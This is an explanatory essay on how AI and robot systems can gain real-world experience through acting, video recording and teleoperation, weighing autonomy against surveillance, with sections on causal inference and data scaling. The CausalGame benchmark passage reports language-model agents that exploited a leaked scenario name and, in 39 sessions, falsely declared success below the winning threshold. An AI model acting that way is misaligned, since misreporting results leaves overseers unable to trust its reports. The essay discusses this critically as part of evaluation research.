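# Getting real-world experience for AI without unrestricted autonomy or mass surveillance

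## What real-world experience gives an AI system, and why it is hard to get safely

AI systems that work among people need to know how the physical and social world behaves, and much of this information is missing from the text on which developers trained the first large language models. Developers can get it by letting a partly trained system act and recording what happens, or by recording people doing the work and training the system on the recordings. The first method gives an unfinished system some freedom to make mistakes near people, while the second can involve filming a great many people. Anyone who plans or approves such data collection must decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

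### Two ways to learn to tidy a kitchen

A household robot might be told to wipe the counter with a sponge, dry it with a paper towel, throw the towel in the bin under the sink, put the mustard in the fridge, wash two plates and stand them in the rack. This order is slightly shortened from one in *MEM* (2026), a paper on memory for robots. One of the paper's smaller experiments involved only opening a fridge. Nothing obvious on the door shows which side the hinge is on, and robots often pull at the wrong edge. Whenever that happened, a person stepped in, and the researchers collected the corrections as data. In the test, a trial succeeded only if the robot opened the door within four grasps. The limit was meant to distinguish a robot that changes sides after a failed pull from one that tries at random until the door opens.

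A single pull on that door settles the matter, which no camera image of it can do. The record of the pull is an example of *interventional data*, the statistical term for records of what followed when someone deliberately changed one thing. A robot that learns by trying uses such results to adjust its *policy*, the learned rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error with a numerical reward for results, such as one point for each plate that reaches the rack. This training requires failures as well as successes, and in a kitchen some failures break plates.

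The robot could instead learn from video of people tidying. Such recordings are *observational data*, records of what happened when the learner did not choose the actions. Much of the current work uses egocentric video, which comes from a camera on a person's head, chest or wrist and shows what the wearer sees and does. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes two systems that learned this way. R3M, which was first trained on a large collection of first-person video, raised success at handling objects by over 20% compared with training from scratch. EgoZero used no robot data. People wore camera glasses for about twenty minutes per task, and the resulting policy succeeded 70% of the time across seven tasks. That is a striking result for so little recording, but seven tasks are a small part of the work in a kitchen, and a 30% failure rate is too high for handling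 glassware. Video also does not show how hard the fingers pressed or whether a different grip would have worked, so it can mislead a learner about cause and effect.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, falls between trying and watching. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how it produces a training example. The operator uses the robot's arms to fold a shirt or pour water while a computer records the robot's state and the view from its cameras. The model then receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement, for example as joint angles. Developers adjust the model according to how far its prediction was from what the operator did. For the model, these recordings are also observational data, because the operator chose every movement. They fit the robot's body well. But each hour of recording requires a robot and a paid operator,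 the operator often feels nothing through the controls, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

A September 2026 demonstration shows how much of the kitchen problem a general model can already handle. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that takes in images and text, to a humanoid robot and put it in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot gathered the coffee bags, threw away the spoiled cartons and fetched some medicine from a drawer, all without training data from that kitchen. The model's knowledge of coffee and spoiled milk came from its earlier training, but the researchers supplied a library of ready-made physical skills for walking, picking, placing and opening drawers. Before starting work, the robot also toured the room with a phone camera, a depth camera and a laser scanner, and the model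 used the scans to build a simulated copy of the kitchen.

The tour supplied *grounded experience*, meaning data from sensors, actions and their results that tie a system's predictions or words to what happens in the world. It also involved both risks at issue. The robot chose its own viewpoints and, later, its own targets, which gave it a degree of *autonomy*, meaning how much a system may decide and do without a person approving each step. It found the medicine by consulting stored images of the room, so those images record where the household keeps its medicine. Whether such a record amounts to *surveillance* depends on who is in it, because surveillance here means systematic recording of people that they cannot readily know about, refuse or limit. An owner who switches the robot on and can erase its memory is not under surveillance in this sense, but a guest who walks through the kitchen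 may be, if robots record the guest in every house the guest visits.

### Why text alone seemed too little

The idea that a machine needs contact with the world, not just language, is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more characters. Harnad allowed that a codebreaker might manage it by relying on a first language and ordinary experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would have nothing to rely on, and Harnad thought a program that only manipulates symbols by rule was in the same position.

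Harnad's proposed solution was to connect words to sensory input. A system would learn to detect the features in its sensor data that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" would attach to the output of that detector, and other words could then get their meaning from descriptions that use names already attached in this way. Harnad considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), his target was symbolic AI, the rule-based programs of the time. Today's language models are neural networks, so his argument may not apply to them in the same way.

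Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text is enough for a language model to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A text corpus contains only the e side of each pair, and adding more text does not supply the i side.

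Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can only send back the sort of praise B used to send. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus fails because it cannot match words to things. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

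Later models have weakened the practical half of this argument. Current models give usable answers to questions like A's. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they also pick up much of what speakers imply without stating it, such as the faint praise in saying only that a colleague is always on time. There is also evidence about the octopus's supposed blind spot. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map these onto the corresponding lists in models trained on images, accurately enough to retrieve a visual concept from its text representation alone. The way people use words seems to preserve much of the structure of what they see, although someone still has to supply the images needed for the mapping.

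Philosophers have not settled whether training on text alone can connect a model's words to the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns patterns in how people describe the world, never the patterns in the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-only models can have states that refer to real things. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning is only reference, the link from word to object, then a text-trained model lacks it, but if meaning also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object, the model may have some. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes the sceptical view as still the most commonly accepted.

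Today's leading models cannot settle whether a system can learn meaning from text alone, because they learn from more than text, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. They take in images, and developers train them partly on what happens when their code runs. Bender and Koller excluded such systems from their argument. They agreed that photographs, records of interaction or even the tests that programmers attach to code could supply some grounding, and that a model might then learn some meaning.

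Whichever theory of meaning is right, text contains only what somebody wrote down. Nobody has written down which side a door's hinge is on in a particular kitchen, or how a wet plate slips in a rubber gripper. Potter cites about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good accessible text in all. Robotics has no comparable public stock of data. Hongyi Chen, who leads the project at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute described in *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*, explains that examples of people grasping and moving things are much harder to gather than text or pictures.

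### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

A bolder argument is that human records will hold AI back even where they are plentiful. David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind that produced the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in 2025. They argued that an AI trained to imitate people can become competent at most of what people do but is unlikely to go far beyond it. Good human data are running out, they wrote, and the data don't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Their hypothetical example is an agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem by spirits, and it would have to test that explanation to get past it, as people did, because no amount of further imitation would correct it.

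Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. In a later talk, reported by Physics World, Silver compared a student cramming for an exam with a baby crawling around a room picking up toys.

Silver and Sutton expect systems that learn from experience to have four features.

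1. **Long streams.** The agent learns over months or years and carries information forward, where a chatbot typically starts afresh with each conversation. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices.
2. **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent does more than exchange text with a user. It runs programs, operates a computer, points a telescope or moves a robot arm in a laboratory, and it registers what happens.
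3. **Grounded rewards.** The training signal comes from consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and pronounces it good gives a prejudgement; a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward. Heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels could all serve. Since no single measure captures what a user wants, they suggest a neural network that combines several according to the user's goal and changes the mixture in response to feedback.
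4. **Non-human reasoning.** The agent may find ways of thinking that do not copy human chains of thought. It may also plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given a proposed action. The health assistant could predict how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym, and compare that with recommending a podcast.

The evidence for this is much stronger in some domains than in others. A proof checker shows clearly whether each attempt succeeded, and a hundred million failed proofs harm nobody. The paper concedes that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality. In a kitchen, for example, each attempt takes real time, the reward is hard to specify, and a mistake can hurt someone.

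Silver and Sutton say their agents "will act autonomously in the real world", and they accept that this raises some safety risks, though they expect some safety benefits too. They say less about the recording their agents require. Their list of dangers includes job losses, misuse, fewer chances for people to intervene and systems that are harder to interpret, but not loss of privacy. Yet an agent that learns by acting on people has to observe them to find out whether it succeeded. The health assistant, for example, can earn its grounded reward only by measuring somebody's heart rate and sleep for months.

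Investors have taken the programme seriously. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to found a laboratory for AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, AI products would have to keep collecting experience after they are sold. A robot would continue learning in the customer's kitchen, and any risks from that learning would arise there too.

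### The conflict as an argument

Put in four steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. Some abilities need data from the world.
2. Getting those data by acting needs autonomy.
3. Getting them by watching needs recording at scale.
4. So more experience means more of one risk or the other.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if acting and watching are the only sources of experience and the risk grows with the amount of experience. A developer might find a third source, or get more learning out of each supervised trial or each hour of video from people who agreed to make it. Acting and recording can also happen together, as in the HomeBody robot's tour of the kitchen and the health assistant's months of measurements, so a developer who cuts down on one does not automatically get more of the other, and may end up with both.

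Each step is a claim that evidence could weaken, and the sections that follow test them as the table shows.

| Step | What would weaken it | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some abilities need data from the world | The ability turns out to need less new data, or a different kind, than its developers assumed | Deciding whether watching is enough or the system must act; Estimating how many hours of human activity are needed |
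| Getting data by acting needs autonomy | The system can practise where mistakes are harmless, learn to predict without acting, or act under tight limits | Practising in simulators and learned world models; Training a system that predicts but does not act; Letting a system act in the real world within limits |
| Getting data by watching needs recording at scale | Fewer hours suffice, the people recorded can truly refuse, or the recordings reveal little about them | Estimating how many hours of human activity are needed; Recording people at work and at home; Reducing what the recordings reveal |
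| More experience means more of one risk or the other | One programme can hold both risks down while the system goes on learning | When supervising the system means watching people; Approving and checking a whole programme; Conclusion: how far the conflict can be reduced |

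## Deciding whether watching is enough or the system must act

Recordings of people cooking can completely answer some of the questions developers face when building a household robot. No amount of video can answer others, because they depend on what would happen if somebody acted differently. Developers can use the theory of cause and effect to sort these questions before anyone installs a camera or switches on a robot.

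### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining.

1. Seeing: how likely is Y, given that someone observes X? The notation is P(y | x). A doctor faces this question when judging what a symptom indicates about a disease.
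2. Doing: how likely is Y if someone sets X to a chosen value? The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone overrides whatever normally determines X. An example is "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?"
3. Imagining: given what did happen, how would things have gone if X had been different? An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

All three levels are based on what Pearl called a *structural causal model*. It contains one function for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background influences outside the model. Representing an action that sets a variable X means replacing X's function with a fixed value and leaving the other functions unchanged. Anyone with the full model of a kitchen could calculate the answer to any question at any level, but developers almost never have it. They have data that the kitchen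 produced, which may fit several different models.

### A lid that seems to make pots boil over

Suppose a developer has recordings of 200 pots of pasta from many kitchens, with these results:

| Heat | Lid | Pots | Boiled over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | On | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| High | Off | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Low | On | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Low | Off | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Of the 100 pots with lids, 74 boiled over, compared with 26 of the 100 without. A robot that only warns the cook can therefore use lids to predict spills in these kitchens. But a robot that took lids off would not prevent spills, because at either heat the same share of pots boils over with or without a lid. The cooks tended to cover the pots they were heating hard, so heat influenced both whether a pot had a lid and whether it boiled over. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*.

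Because the recordings include the heat, the developer can work this out without touching a pot. The raw figure of 74% gives high heat a weight of 0.8, since 80 of the 100 covered pots were on high heat: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If someone covered every pot regardless of heat, high heat would have its ordinary weight of 0.5, since half of all the pots were on high heat. The calculation is called *adjustment*:

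P(boils over | do(lid on)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The same sum for pots without lids also gives 0.5. For this to work, heat must be the only important common cause of lids and spills. The developer has to judge that from knowledge of cooking, because the table doesn't prove it. The recordings must also contain both covered and uncovered pots at each heat. If every cook had covered every pot on high heat, there would be no uncovered ones to compare them with.

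Now suppose the cameras never captured the heat. The developer has only the 74% and the 26%, and can't tell whether the extra spills come entirely from the heat or whether the lids themselves cause them. Another million videos would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't answer that question. Someone has to intervene, for example by tossing a coin for each pot to decide whether it gets a lid. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the heat, any large remaining difference must come from the lid.

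The smaller the effect, the more pots this needs. A common rule of thumb for planning trials gives a total of about 35 pots for a gap of 48 percentage points and around 3,200 for a gap of 5 points, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

Neither solution requires giving a robot any freedom to act. A cook can toss the coin, and recording the position of the stove's knob is even easier. That recording adds the missing variable without filming anyone else.

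Even the coin toss can't answer questions at the third level, about what would have happened to a particular pot. The two 50% figures are averages, so they are consistent with the lid making no difference to any pot, but also with it changing the outcome for up to a fifth of the pots and causing as many spills as it prevents. We can't tell which is true because no cook can boil the same pot both with and without its lid. This matters if a householder wants to know whether the robot's lid caused last night's mess, but much less if the robot only has to choose what to do next.

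### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the pots are the normal case. By their *causal hierarchy theorem*, if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, there is zero probability that complete information at one level settles every question at a higher level. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. For every model, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but different results under intervention. Answering a question at one level therefore takes knowledge from that level or a higher one.

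Knowledge here includes assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a ban on learning causes from observation. The adjustment for heat was legitimate because the developer assumed something about how kitchens work. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe the general method as an engine that takes a question, the available data and a diagram of what is assumed to affect what. It then determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to compute the answer. A developer can draw the diagram and run this check before collecting anything.

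The theorem still applies to a bigger model trained on the same records. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a related limit for language models. Fine-tuning, preference training and examples in the prompt all produce predictors that cannot distinguish between causal diagrams that generate similar observational data. The paper's solution is to leave the language model unchanged and ask it what particular interventions would do, while a separate program updates the probability of each candidate diagram. On problems with up to 24 variables, this did much better than fine-tuning. But the method depends on the language model's answers being right, and perhaps nobody has written down the relevant facts about an unfamiliar kitchen.

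### When an imitator copies the wrong cue

Ordinary testing can miss this problem in robots that learn by imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two neural networks trained to copy a human driver. One gets images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks copy the recordings well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light doesn't come on until the car brakes. In *causal confusion* like this, the learned policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it.

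The usual test, running the policy on recordings held back from training, doesn't reveal such errors, because the same expert made those recordings and the light goes with braking in them too. In an earlier driving study cited by de Haan and colleagues, which used a realistic video game, a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's held-back actions better than one without it. But when the two networks drove, the one without the history covered 86% more distance and averaged 3.4 collisions, against 6.5 for the other. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. In the game Pong, adding a symbol that showed the previous move improved prediction but worsened play.

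De Haan and colleagues' solution uses a small number of interventions. They trained one network that could run with any combination of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different combinations and kept the one that scored best. This took tens of trial runs in two simple control tasks, while a rival imitation method needed about 1,500 on one of them. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked in the control tasks, but not in the video games. They tested the solution only in simple simulated settings, so the results are evidence that a few well-chosen trials can show which cues matter, but weaker evidence of how many trials a kitchen would require.

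Larger robot models still learn misleading correlations. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes policies that depend on the camera angle, background or lighting that happened to accompany success in training. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour, and the policy learned to use the colour as a cue. After the misleading demonstrations were identified and the dataset was rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

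In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to correct a large robot policy, using moments when a human operator took over. If the module receives the large policy's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. They proved that this happens for any training set, so more data cannot fix it. Withholding the proposed action from the module solved the problem. In a test of pushing a plug into a socket, two hours of human data raised success from 10% to 53.3%.

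Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also note that some researchers dispute this diagnosis and blame the mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the policy's own actions lead to. On either view, a developer can respond in much the same way, by letting the policy run under supervision and collecting corrections where it goes wrong.

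### Learning how to experiment by watching experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system can learn how to experiment from records of somebody else experimenting, then run its own experiments later. The hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't mean that a system trained only on records can never find out what causes what.

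The main test used five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. These causal links, their strengths and the amount of random noise changed in every episode. Each episode began with five exploration steps, in which the player could set one variable at a time to a high or low value and see how the others responded. The player then had to make a named variable as large as possible. An expert program played first. It intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the causal links from the results and took the best action. The learner, a neural network, never played during training and only learned to predict the expert's next action.

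The training data also left out part of the causal structure. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through other variables. In the test episodes, the learner had to maximise E, and D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The learner could not have memorised the answer, because changing D had never changed E in any record it had seen, but it still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of two simple rules of thumb and two strategies based on correlations.

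The learner could also choose which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed which ones. The learner correctly experimented on those five, including combinations it had never seen anyone test.

These results depended on the learner being free to intervene at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues let the learner only watch the variables during the exploration phase, it did much worse, though still better than with no exploration at all. The variety of the training records also mattered. The original records covered 1,277 different arrangements of arrows. The learner handled new arrangements less well when the records covered 428, and poorly when they covered 195.

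A record of someone else's experiment is interventional data, even for a learner that only reads it. The expert's records qualify because the expert changed each variable in a fixed order, regardless of the values of the others. Teleoperation recordings and video of ordinary cooking are only observational, so they won't teach experimentation as well as the expert's records did. A cook who already knows which burner runs hot doesn't test it, so an imitator would see which burner the cook chose but not the test that justified the choice.

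Spoken or written explanations can fill some of this gap. In another of the team's tasks, an object earned a reward for being unique in colour, shape or texture. In some training records the rewarded object was unique in all three, so the records could not show which feature counted. Learners that had to predict an explanation naming one feature later chose by that feature when a different object was unique in each. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, managed a related task from four written examples, but it extended the strategy to a new feature only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Similarly, a cook who says "I'm covering this because it's on high" tells a developer the heat setting, which the camera missed.

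Lampinen and colleagues note that their causal diagrams were small and had no feedback loops, and that the learner had few possible actions. They also expect systems trained by acting to be more robust. Their result suggests that recordings can teach a robot in a new home to pull at the other edge when a fridge door is stuck, but the robot still has to try this itself.

### What a capable agent must have learned

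A sufficiently general agent must know how the world works to act well, as Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025), so we cannot avoid all this by building one without that knowledge. Their result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that a robot could respond to what it senses without any internal representation, because the world is its own best model.

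Their agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". Two numbers describe how good it is. The first, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any goal it can handle. The second, δ, is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 means that it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Let p be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover an estimate p̂ whose error satisfies

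|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a pot boils over with probability 0.9 when the robot turns up the heat. If the agent handles goals with 11 sub-goals and δ is 0.1, the estimate of that probability is within 14 percentage points of the truth. With 101 sub-goals, it is within 4.5. The proof relies on offering the agent pairs of goals that it cannot both achieve. For example, the agent might choose between making the pot boil over at least 80 times in 100 tries and making it boil over fewer than 80 times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the threshold at which its choice switches reveals the probability.

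The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, rules that stay the same over time and an agent that can see everything relevant. A kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues did test agents less competent than the theorem assumes. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, so the theorem doesn't apply to a simple reflex device.

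A developer therefore still needs knowledge about the results of actions when using a training method with no explicit world model, because an agent that becomes general enough will have that knowledge in its policy anyway. The theorem doesn't specify how the knowledge gets there. In the experiment, the agents learned from records of randomly chosen actions, as in the coin toss for lids but on a larger scale. Someone or something had to take those actions, but it did not have to be the finished agent. Some developers go further and train systems that only predict, leaving all experiments to people. A model trained mainly on video may need action labels for only a small part of its data.

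The recovered model also does not always show what causes what. A robot could predict exactly what happens when it turns the knob without knowing whether foam causes steam or steam causes foam, if the two always appear together. Those predictions are enough to pursue new goals in the same kitchen. But Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in an earlier paper that an agent needs to know more about causes to adapt when the kitchen itself changes.

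### How well language-model agents experiment

A system allowed to intervene still has to choose useful interventions and draw the right conclusions. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested this with language-model agents, which take actions over many steps and see the results.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on designing simulated drones. Each model divided protection among seven parts, including the engine, the wing and the antenna. It could send out up to 200 drones in 10 batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 drones. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gave off a signal that helped the enemy find the drone, so most survivors had broken antennas. Since the models saw damage reports only from survivors, strengthening the antenna looked sensible but made survival less likely. In another group, hidden electromagnetic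 interference was common at low altitude, so low altitude itself seemed to destroy the drones. MBZUAI, the university that led the work, says in *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) that this group was based on William Farr's conclusion in the 1850s that high ground protected Londoners from cholera, when the cause was dirty water lower down.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, kept 68.0% of its drones alive on average. The best possible designs would have saved 78–85%, and an agent typically needed about 75% to win. Choosing protection at random saved 52%. When the researchers removed survivorship bias from the data, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so a good part of the shortfall came from misleading records. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the cause. Other language models graded the explanations, with only moderate agreement, but the agents'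 designs show a similar problem. In 74% of the antenna sessions, the agent barely varied at least one part. One agent found a weak-antenna design that saved 70%, but then submitted a worse one.

The software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents that picked it up did 18.5 points better on average. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak before collecting their main results. In 39 sessions, agents also declared success with designs that had measured well below the winning threshold. Anyone who lets an agent run experiments should therefore check the measurements rather than rely on the agent's report.

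*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' predictions separately from their understanding of cause and effect. The agents studied imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affected one another and a resonance frequency. An agent could change properties of one crystal, then had to predict the frequency of another that followed the same rules and state which properties affected which. The researchers scored this causal diagram with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed links that are real with the share of real links that the agent found.

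With six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting got these results:

| What the agent could do | Correct predictions | F1 for the causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only observe | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observe, then intervene | 80% | 0.80 |

Observation was better for predicting an undisturbed crystal, just as lids were a good warning sign in the recorded kitchens, while intervention was better for finding causes. Agents that intervened without observing first did badly on both measures because they had nothing to narrow down the possibilities. With seven variables, the same model's predictions fell to 64% correct even when it could both observe and intervene.

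Agents left about half of their permitted interventions unused, and failed runs often ended with a theory that contradicted data the agent had already collected, so a lack of opportunities to intervene was not the main problem. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, one extra step that compared the theory with the data raised correct predictions on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%, without giving the agent more freedom to act.

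Both benchmarks use artificial worlds, and neither includes the GPT-6 models released later in 2026, so current systems may do better. Until someone tests them, a developer has little reason to assume that more freedom to experiment will by itself lead an agent to identify causes correctly.

### A procedure for deciding

A developer can apply these results in four steps.

1. List the questions the system must answer, and mark each as seeing, doing or imagining. "How do pots behave?" is too vague to mark. A robot that only has to warn about spills may need nothing beyond seeing.
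2. Mark the questions that recorded variables settle. For each question about doing, write down what could influence both the action and its result. Check that the recordings include those variables and that both choices occur at each of their values. If one is missing, a sensor on a stove knob may be a better purchase than more video.
3. Look for experiments that others have already run, such as published trials and manufacturers' tests. Recordings can also contain accidental ones: a household whose lids spent a week in a packing box has run a rough trial of cooking without them. Borrowed experiments have limits, though. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions in place of its own, its predictions on four-variable problems went from 48% to 90% correct, but its causal diagrams got worse.
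4. Count the interventions left, and decide who will carry them out. One per variable was enough in the five-variable test by Lampinen and colleagues, whereas small effects in noisy conditions can take thousands. A person or a test bench can do many of them before the robot enters a home.

For the kitchen robot, the list might begin like this:

| Question | What settles it | Interventions left |
|---|---|---|
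| How often do pots boil over in these homes? | Recordings | None |
| Do lids cause spills? | Recordings that include the heat, or a coin toss for each pot | None, or about 35 pots if the effect is large |
| How tightly can this gripper hold a wet glass? | The maker's tests, if they used a similar glass | None, or a series of trials on a test bench |
| Which side of this fridge door opens? | A pull on the door | One or two in each home |

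Only the fridge question requires the robot to experiment in somebody's home, and the developer can limit that experiment to a gentle pull.

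## Estimating how many hours of human activity are needed

The main argument for filming people on a large scale is that more hours of video produce better robots. Experiments from 2026 support this, but they show that each extra hour helps less than the one before, and that half an hour can be enough for a single simple task. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many hours a particular robot requires before deciding how many people to record.

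### What twenty times more video achieved

For *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and factories, covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. Software estimated the positions of the camera wearer's wrists and fingers, and a model learned to predict their next movements from the camera image and a written instruction. This was *pretraining*, a broad first stage before developers adapt a model to a particular robot and task. The researchers pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then trained each one on a small number of teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe.

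Their first measure was *validation loss*, here the average squared error when a model predicts hand movements in recordings it has not seen. The loss fell in a nearly perfect straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours. The fit had an R² of 0.998, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the loss L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, with a loss of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

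Every doubling of D lowers the loss by the same amount, 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.002. That reduction takes 1,000 hours of new recording when starting from 1,000 hours, and 20,000 when starting from 20,000. Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling, but each additional hour lowers the loss by less than the one before. At 20,000 hours, one more hour lowers it by a twentieth as much as at 1,000. The line also can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero loss at about three million hours.

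The robots improved along with the predictions. Their average task completion score rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours to 0.71 after 20,000, or about 0.09 each time the hours doubled. The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that the robots finished 71% of their attempts. In a task that involves moving fruit with tongs, for example, picking up the tongs earns 0.4.

The team also recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a teleoperated robot doing 344 tabletop tasks, with the same camera arrangement for both. The researchers left this much smaller, matched set out of the scaling test, so it accounts for none of the rise from 0.30 to 0.71. It mattered in a harder test, where the robot got only one demonstration of each new task, along with 100 matched recordings of people doing it. Models trained on both the large and the small set succeeded 88% of the time at folding shirts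 and 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles. Models that lacked either set failed. The 20,000 hours of general video were therefore not enough for learning from one demonstration without the roughly 54 hours of matched recordings.

### Tests on other collections

A similar experiment later in the year found a smaller gain. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained the same model design with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the robot and simulation data the same. The robot then attempted four tasks 20 times each: tidying a tabletop, dealing cards, preparing fruit juice and picking up eggs. Success rose from 50% with no human video to 65% with all of it, and a score with partial credit rose from 69.4% to 87.5%. Both measures improved at every step. But the 15-point rise in success is 12 extra successes in 80 trials. By the rule of thumb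 from the earlier pasta example, a test of this size reliably detects only gaps of about 22 points or more. The steady rise makes luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

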